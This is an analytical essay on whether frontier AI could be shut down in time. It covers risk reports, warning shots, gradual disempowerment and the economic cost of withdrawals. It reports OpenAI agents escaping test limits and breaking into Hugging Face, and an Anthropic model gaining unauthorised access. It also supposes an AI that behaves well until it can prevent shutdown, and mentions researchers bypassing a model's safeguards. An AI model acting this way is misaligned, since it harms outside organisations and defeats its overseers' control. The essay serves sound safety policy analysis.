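In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that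 estimate. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

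The reason they gave, limited capability, matters more for the window than the rating does. The risk of such a catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model is able to cause one, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that the safeguards fail. Suppose these are 1%, 20% and 50%. The risk is then 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two chances stay the same, the risk is 5%. Reassurance based on limited capability therefore weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing else gets worse. METR had relied on the same reason before, when it agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage partly because the model could not do very much (METR, 2025).

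Evaluators are also running out of tests hard enough to find the limits of models' abilities, which they rely on to judge risk. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* replied that the company had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the tests of autonomy, so its judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

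METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low at that date. But an early warning that outsiders can confirm only after almost four months is of limited use if, as Amodei fears, the dangerous period may begin within six to twelve months.

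A record without accidents is also weaker reassurance than it looks. In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident without several weeks of use in which nothing had gone wrong. Only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, did Anthropic discover that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems in January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). This happened during a hacking test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict the clean record in ordinary use, but it does show that incidents may be unknown because nobody has looked in the right place.

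At the usual 95% confidence level, even six weeks truly without an incident cannot rule out an average of almost one incident every two weeks. The count of incident-free weeks starts over when a new model replaces the old one.

### The hope for a warning shot

Many people who doubt that theory or tests will persuade governments hope for a "warning shot", an event harmful enough to convince decision-makers that AI is dangerous but limited enough that people can recover and act on what they learned. Such an event could move the warrant point earlier by raising *p* while the systems involved are still weak enough to stop.

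Evidence of danger may never arrive in time. An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down would have reason to behave well until it could prevent the shutdown, so people might see no sign of trouble until it was too late. However, that AI and every other AI of similar ability would have to be very patient. With several companies running many models, some seem likely to misbehave before they can get away with it. The attack in July 2026 is evidence for this, since the model mainly responsible was among the most capable in existence and people still stopped it.

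People may also learn the wrong lesson from an accident. If they blame faulty software when the cause lies in how the developer trained the model, they will repair the software and the behaviour will return somewhere else. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the July attack mainly as a security problem and only later as the result of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its own incidents were best explained by a misconfigured test and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies have an interest in the more comfortable explanation, although sometimes it will be correct.

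The event may also come too late for a shutdown to work, either because the AI has spread beyond anyone's reach or because other models have gained the same abilities. OpenAI expects that many models outside the company, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that carried out the July attack. If so, shutting down one company's model, even the day after an accident, would not stop the others.

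### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The earlier of the two dates for the incident's origins comes from Fortune (2026), which reported what OpenAI staff said at a security conference.

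| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 or 12 May | The activity that led to the attack begins inside OpenAI |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of it |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 9 July | The agents begin to attack outside companies |
| 11 July | They enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
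| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

For several days neither company knew what had happened. Hugging Face went to the police. When Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was among those affected, and did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

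The harm was real but limited. Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered software it released. Within OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, but the company reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage.

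The public learned the scale of the attack in stages. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, one week of an episode that lasted about ten weeks.

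OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and rewrote its procedure for responding to alarms. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic also slowed some training after its own incidents. Cotra writes that by late September, the incidents and an apparent acceleration of AI progress had convinced a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon.

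Governments had done less. On 30 September a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", where METR's president urged lawmakers to work from reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The companies' slowdown was also partial. In November ABC News reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

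A warning shot can fail to produce agreement partly because people start from different estimates of the risk. Suppose someone gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and thinks an incident like this one is 80% likely if AI is on that path and 20% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the incident should raise their estimate to about 17%. Someone who used the same likelihoods but started at 0.1% should rise only to about 0.4%. In the previous section's invented example, shutting down a model that firms depend on was warranted above roughly 17%, so the first person would now be at the threshold and the second far below it. A third person, who blames a badly built test and thinks the incident equally likely either way, has no reason to change their estimate.

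### Did the warning come early or late?

There was plenty of evidence of danger before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI acted on it late. Seven weeks before the attack, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on how companies including OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations without permission, though not ones that would be hard to stop, according to URIBurner's summary, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). Two OpenAI employees had also warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time, the New York Times reported in a passage quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

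OpenAI's own timeline shows roughly how long the company took to respond. On 26 May, the agents first gained internet access they weren't supposed to have, and a team noticed such access at about that time. The model was for internal research only, so stopping it would have sacrificed very little, and even a small probability of harm was enough to warrant doing so. Shutting down that one model therefore seems to have been warranted from late May. OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, 54 days after the agents first gained access. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI's shutdown prevented none of the harm there.

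Shutdown was still feasible, though, because OpenAI could stop the agents and isolate the model once it understood what was happening. Much of the delay was also avoidable. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Other delays have been longer, such as the roughly seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident.

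Premise 1 therefore looks false for one internal model. There was sufficient evidence while the developer could still shut the model down easily, but the developer failed to notice it and decide to act. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether to shut down all frontier AI, a far more drastic step that a break-in with limited damage doesn't warrant for anyone who starts from a low estimate of the danger.

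The next warning may also be less visible. Booth reports that the laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose this one. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Hugging Face had a reason to speak up because it was the victim, but when an AI misbehaves only inside the company that built it, outsiders may never find out.

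### When no single step is the dangerous one

Some dangers may develop gradually, without any event that could serve as a warning shot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, even without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI plotting against them.

On this argument, economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them as workers and taxpayers. About 60% of US national income goes to labour, a share that has barely changed in a century. If AI does the work instead, firms no longer need to keep workers content, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that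 insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist. For example, AI companies that have grown rich can spend money to influence the politicians who might have restrained them. In the worst case, people can no longer secure even food and shelter.

When the harm comes from a combination of steps, the whole process can justify a shutdown even if no single step does. Suppose an economy has 100 sectors, and people will permanently lose control if AI goes on running more than 60 of them. Switching AI off in one sector does 1 unit of harm, and losing control does 100. If AI already runs 80 sectors, switching it off in any one of them does 1 unit of harm and prevents none. Switching it off in 20 does 20 units of harm and prevents 100. A regulator who considers each sector separately would decide against shutdown all 80 times, and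 each decision would be correct on its own. Only a shutdown or restriction covering a large part of all AI would help, because if one model were withdrawn, another would take over its work.

The usual signs of trouble might also be missing. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the economy could grow quickly and most people could get richer while their influence declined.

Critics doubt that the process would go so far. They argue that when wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the machines, who could spend it as they like, and governments could tax it and share it out. On this view, a small group of people would probably become extremely powerful, which is bad but different from everyone losing power. Critics also ask why the leaders of a few states and companies would let themselves be pushed aside if their AI systems advised them honestly about where things were heading.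 If the systems were not honest, the danger would be ordinary misalignment, and the theory would add little.

Defenders answer that institutions, more than individuals, will own and direct most AI. An AI that faithfully serves a company or ministry may still work against the people in it, because what helps an organisation survive may not be good for anyone. This seems right, but it leaves open how strong competitive pressure would be compared with powerful people's wish to stay in charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their place in society. Mass unemployment could cause enough unrest to stop it.

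A shutdown of all frontier AI depends on people's influence over firms and governments. If the danger is that people are gradually losing that influence, waiting for overwhelming evidence would use up the authority and support needed to act on it. The most direct objection is that a slow process leaves time to respond. People would see the problem develop over years and could correct it with far better information than anyone has now, and even a two-year delay would matter little if the change took thirty. For a shutdown, though, that time is useful only while people still have enough influence to carry it out.

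Labour's share of national income might give an earlier signal, since it would probably fall before elections or laws lost their force. A fall of a few percentage points would be hard to interpret, because trade, taxes and the market power of large firms can also affect the share. Governments could decide in advance how large a fall, over how many years, would lead them to restrict AI, rather than deciding after many voters had lost their bargaining power.

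## Economic dependence and the cost of switching off

A government that shuts down an AI has to accept the losses that follow. Premise 2 of the argument is that these losses grow as AI becomes more capable, so they are hardest to accept when a shutdown is most needed. The number of people who use AI is not a good test of this premise, because people can use a technology every day and still find it easy to give up.

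### Use, substitutes and dependence

Dependence on a technology is a matter of how well and how soon something else could do the same work. Hundreds of millions of people use the same web search engine every day, but most could switch to another within a minute. A patient with kidney failure may use a dialysis machine only three times a week but could not survive long without it. The substitute for an AI model might be an older model from the same company, a competitor's model, ordinary software or a person.

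Dependence is the loss that remains once people have turned to the best substitute they can find. Two numbers describe it: the share of output people lose in the first days after a withdrawal, and the time they need to recover. If output climbs back at a steady rate, then

total loss = ½ × initial loss × recovery time

Suppose switching off an AI cuts one firm's output by 40% at first, and the firm recovers steadily over 10 working days. It loses the equivalent of two days' output. Another firm loses only 10% at first but takes 200 working days to recover at a steady rate, so it loses ten days' output. A comparison made in the first week would wrongly rank the first firm as more dependent. For a hospital or a power grid, the same measure would count missed diagnoses or hours of blackout.

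Recovery can also be incomplete. A firm might make 100 units a day before it has AI and 120 with it. When it loses the AI, output falls to 90 because some experienced staff have left and others are out of practice. After a year of hiring and retraining, output is back at 100. Of the 30 units lost at first, 20 were the gain from AI, which the firm can't keep without it. The other 10 were lost because the old way of working had decayed, and the firm could have avoided that loss by keeping a fallback. Both losses belong in *K*, the cost of shutdown.

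### What the adoption figures can show

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. The share of businesses using AI is a poor measure of what they would lose if AI were shut down, because it counts a café that writes its menu with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around AI.

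In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The daily figure is the better guide to the first days of a shutdown, because someone who opens a chatbot every few months would not notice a week without it. If each daily user lost 10% of their output and everyone's work were equally valuable, total output would fall by 1.6%. If each lost half, it would fall by 8%. These losses are hypothetical, since Gallup did not ask how much output people would lose without AI. They also leave out AI that works unattended or inside other software, which employees may not count as using AI.

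Profit is an imperfect measure of how much companies depend on AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, but the other 63% may still depend on it. When every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, so no firm's profit rises even though each would now struggle without the tool. The 37% also combines tiny effects with large ones. Still, the share stayed flat while models became much more capable, which is mild evidence that dependence does not rise in step with capability.

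The largest numbers are for chatbots. OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, 2026). The two figures can't be added together, because many people probably use both. That overlap makes it easier to shut down one company's systems, since those people already know an alternative, but it doesn't help if both companies stop.

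### How dependence deepens

People who hand a task to a machine may lose the ability to do it themselves. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Late in 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, and the doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the doctors did without it in the three months afterwards. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

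This corresponds to the firm whose output drops below 100. On the days without AI, the doctors did worse than they had before they ever used it, by between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval). But the study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations including those done with AI, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the fall. The researchers did not measure how quickly the doctors' skill would have returned if the centres had removed the AI, and the cost of a long shutdown depends heavily on that.

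Skills also disappear when the people who have them leave. According to the same Fortune article, Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is well under 1% of US jobs, and some companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But the count omits people companies never hired because AI could do a beginner's work. Ten years later, those people would have been the experienced staff a firm needs when it loses its AI.

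Firms also reorganise their work around AI. GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code, recorded 1.4 billion commits (saved changes) a month in April 2026 and 2.9 billion four months later. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* links the growth to code written by AI. Commits measure activity and are weak evidence of whether the code is useful. But once other software relies on a piece of code, somebody has to maintain it. If AI wrote the code and no employee has read it closely, a firm that loses the AI is left with more code than its staff can maintain, and going back to its 2023 working methods would not solve that.

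Investors and builders have a stake in AI even where its users could easily do without it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend. Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. The effect is small partly because most of the money goes on imports. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

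A worldwide shutdown would end much of this investment, while withdrawing one model would barely affect it. The direct loss to GDP looks bearable, although a crash in AI shares could do wider damage. The effect on support for a shutdown may matter more, because shareholders and construction workers have reason to oppose one even if AI has not yet made anyone else much more productive. Opposition can therefore build up before ordinary firms depend on AI.

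Computer security differs from the other cases because defenders need AI partly to counter attackers who also have it. Suppose a bank's security team uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software, and criminals use AI to look for the same flaws. If the bank loses its model and the criminals keep theirs, the bank is worse off than it was before either side had AI. The harm to security therefore depends on whose models are shut down. Stopping only one law-abiding company's models could leave its customers exposed. A shutdown of all frontier AI may do less harm to security because, if it worked, the attackers would lose their models too.

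### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Surveys can only suggest what people would lose without AI, but people have actually lost access to it on several occasions. These occasions differ mainly in what remained available.

| Withdrawal | How long it lasted | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About four weeks | Other AI tools, and ChatGPT by getting round the block |
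| Fable 5, 2026 | 19 days | Anthropic's older models and every competitor |
| ChatGPT for some users, April 2026 | 1 hour 42 minutes | Every competitor |
| All current Claude models (frequent errors), November 2026 | 1 hour 18 minutes | Every competitor |
| All chatbots, for ten volunteers | Four working days | Search engines and other people |

The most informative case of a single model being shut down began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the company received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's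 own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models running.

The order came without a detailed explanation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company complied within hours of the order. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

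Anthropic protested that officials were recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is a very large number of users for a product three days old, but it is almost no evidence of how much they had come to rely on it.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured what some of those users lost. The study followed programmers on GitHub who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can record the model it used. It compared 297 people who had used Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who had used the older Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable. The second group was included to account for changes that affected programmers in general, such as a quiet week. If the Fable users' results had dropped relative to that group when Fable disappeared and risen again when it came back, the model would have been the most likely cause.

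During those first three days, 82% of the Fable users' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) named Fable. During the suspension, under 1% named Fable and 75% named Opus 4.8. The switch took less than a day. On SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming ability, Opus 4.8 scores 69% and Fable scores 80%, so the programmers had moved to a clearly weaker model.

Their work barely changed. The share of pull requests that they merged into a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Including pull requests that named no model, each programmer opened an average of 4.8 a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended. By the measure of dependence above, the initial loss was too small to detect, so there was no recovery to measure.

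This evidence is limited, partly because these programmers had merged about 93% of their pull requests even before Fable, which left a better model little room to raise the figure. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, programmers had merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that the programmer thought the work was finished, but not whether the code was good or whether the programmer had to stay late to finish it. The study could also identify the model in only about 1% of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code. Hua found no improvement after five ordinary upgrades to newer models either, and suggests that programmers mostly give AI tasks that the older models could already do.

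Even with perfect measurements, Fable would be an easy case. Three days is too short for people to forget how to work without a tool or for a firm to reorganise itself around one. The programmers could still use their previous model, from the same company and in the same software, or switch to a competitor's within a few minutes. If the government had also withdrawn Opus 4.8, or had waited a year, users might have lost much more.

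After Fable returned, it accounted for only 27% of the same programmers' pull requests, so most of their work went on without it. This doesn't prove that most of them had stopped wanting it, since price may have kept people away. Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July and charged extra afterwards.

Anthropic may have lost more than its customers did. On 12 July the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because of the uncertainty around access to Fable. When customers have good substitutes, a shutdown harms them little, but they may leave and not come back. A company that stops its own model therefore faces a cost that society as a whole does not, because the sales it loses go to rivals. This could make companies reluctant to carry out shutdowns that would cost everyone else little.

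Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the organisations that used it for defence, unlike Fable's users, had no equal substitute. On 26 June, five days before Fable returned, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a first group, which Bove puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Officials may have trusted this group more than the public. But restoring Mythos first also fits the view that dependence was greatest where the substitutes were worst, even though Mythos had far fewer users.

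The suspension also shows that a shutdown can be cheap but unwarranted. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, removing Fable did almost nothing to stop anyone who wanted to find them, and in the formula for warrant, *K* was small but *q*, the chance that shutdown averts the harm, was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers can check it by running the same tasks.

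### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for the way OpenAI collected personal data. It lifted the ban at the end of the month. Economists have compared Italians with people in neighbouring countries to measure the ban's effects, and their results disagree.

In an early estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. The study measured output by releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant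 change, nor did programmers without an affiliation.

The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. They found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed roughly a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). In the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record any output, perhaps because they no longer spent time on its mistakes.

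*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found different results. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and pull requests, by 6.4%. Programmers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. The productivity of less experienced programmers depended most on ChatGPT, which contradicts the other result.

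The two studies may disagree partly because they covered different lengths of time. A programmer who loses a tool on Saturday can spend the next week finishing work already under way, so the loss appears only when new work begins. If so, a study that covers only the first few days of a withdrawal can understate dependence. The studies also used different comparison countries and counted output differently, so this explanation is plausible, but neither study establishes it.

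Investors seem to have expected much greater harm. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed firms. A month of lost output cannot explain a gap that large, because even if an entire firm became 6.4% less productive for a month, it would lose only about 0.5% of a year's output. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or the gap may have had other causes. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by the same economists, found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

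All of these estimates concern a leaky ban on one product, ChatGPT, which was then four months old. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool built for writing code. Searches for virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another country, jumped as soon as the ban began. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how much Italians would lose today if they had no AI at all.

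### Outages

An unexpected chatbot outage affects all users at once, which makes it a useful test of the first hours of a shutdown. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used such outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a similar drop of 5.6% in trading by small investors.

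A 6% fall in trading is a clear sign that investors use AI, but it is a poor measure of harm because an investor who waits two hours to buy a share usually loses very little. Cheng told Lee that there is no need to fear one tool's failure shutting down the market, since large financial institutions use several competing tools.

More recent outages have been short. OpenAI lost part of its service on 20 April 2026 from about 7:18 to 9:00 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) reported that the fault also stopped some people from logging in to Codex, its programming tool, and to its developer platform. On 25 July, ChatGPT and Codex failed for users around the world. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the disruption as significant but not as causing any of the harms the database tracks, such as injury.

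The failure at Anthropic on 23 November is more informative about shutting down a whole company. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists simultaneous errors on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models. In June, Fable's users had moved to another Claude model, but that option was unreliable in November, and anyone who could not wait had to go to another company. Many requests probably still got through, so the effect on users was milder than a complete shutdown would be.

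Services from separate companies can also go down at the same time. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. A firm that pays for a second chatbot as a backup may find that both rely on the same supplier.

No AI outage has lasted long enough to test recovery from a long shutdown. During an outage, people put off work and catch up when the service returns. A programmer who loses two hours in the morning and works two hours later in the evening gets the same amount done that day. In a shutdown of several months, people would have to do the work some other way or drop it.

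### Four days without any chatbot

In each case so far, people still had other AI to use. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up all chatbots based on large language models for four working days. Most were students in their twenties, and the others included a junior programmer and an English teacher. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use AI, 200 in all, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

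Most of them kept working, but more slowly and less well. They found ordinary web searches hard work, hesitated to bother other people with questions, and sent emails they would normally have asked a chatbot to polish. Some put tasks off until the four days were over. One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and did not think she could. The programmer called himself a developer "who can't even catch a bug". All ten said that using AI had held back their skills.

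But some understood their work better when they had to reason it through, and two found other people more helpful than the chatbot.

A study of ten volunteers cannot show how much output a country would lose, and the researchers chose these ten because they relied heavily on AI. The volunteers also knew when their access would return, so it made sense to postpone work. The student's remark is the most worrying result for anyone planning a longer shutdown. She has no older way of doing the task to go back to, so she would have to learn it for the first time. But in one respect the study makes giving up AI look harder than it would be in a general shutdown. The volunteers felt they were falling behind colleagues who still had AI, and nobody would have that advantage if everyone lost it together.

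### The Pentagon and Claude

Organisations that have built a model into their systems may need much longer to replace it than a programmer who can pick another from a menu. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms letting the Pentagon use AI for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Most agencies had to stop at once, but the Associated Press reported that the Pentagon had six months to phase the models out because they were already part of military systems. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn reports that the military then had to stop using the models and defence contractors could not use them in government work.

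Six months is the closest thing to an official estimate of recovery time in any of these cases, but it is rough. An administration that wanted to punish the company had reason to set a short deadline, and military officials had reason to ask for a long one. The estimate is also for replacing a single supplier when others were available to take over. Replacing all AI in the same systems would presumably take longer or be impossible.

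The government did not hold to its break with Anthropic either. Federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June, four months after the president had told all of them to stop using Anthropic's products. The legal position was still unsettled in the autumn. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's in September. A government with the authority and motive to drop a supplier can still make exceptions when that supplier has the best tool for a task the government cares about.

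### From one model to all of them

Adding up the costs of shutting down each frontier AI model separately would greatly underestimate the cost of shutting them all down, because each separate shutdown leaves the substitutes in place. Suppose a firm uses three models, each for 10% of its work, and any of them could take over from the others. If it loses one or two, it loses no work, because what remains can still do all 30%. If it loses all three, it loses the whole 30% at once, even though the losses from removing each model separately add up to zero.

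So the small losses in June 2026 are good evidence only about withdrawing one new model. Shutting down one company's systems is an intermediate case, because its customers could turn to rivals only if the rivals had enough chips to serve them. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users probably could not all move within a few days, however similar the competing products are.

The economic loss from shutting down all frontier AI depends largely on whether weaker models may keep running. Hua found that programmers who went back from Fable to Opus 4.8 lost little or nothing. If authorities stopped only the newest and most dangerous generation everywhere, and people kept the previous one, the loss of current output might also be small. Nobody has tested going back several generations, and the result for one generation gives no reason to expect a small loss from going back five.

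The initial loss of 1.6% to 8% of output calculated earlier is a rough estimate of what a country would lose if it had to give up AI altogether. Jones estimates that society in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce deaths from Covid, which falls within that range. This suggests that the United States could still survive the withdrawal of AI, at a cost comparable to what people recently paid for their safety. The range would be too low if AI that runs unattended already does a great deal of work, and it ignores falling share prices and any loss of safety in hospitals or computer networks.

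Premise 2 is therefore wrong about a newly released model, because even if the model is very capable, its users have not had time to depend on it. People depend more on a model the longer it is in use and the fewer good substitutes it has. If a developer discovers within weeks that a new model is dangerous, dependence is unlikely to prevent its shutdown. The premise is more plausible for AI as a whole. As AI becomes more capable, it attracts more users and takes over more kinds of work, and firms then let the alternatives decay, though this takes years. The same process could weaken people's influence over whether to shut AI down, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts.

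If a worldwide halt lasted decades, firms would have time to retrain staff and rebuild their processes, so the initial disruption would be small compared with the lost benefits of AI.

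## Whether an AI would resist being shut down

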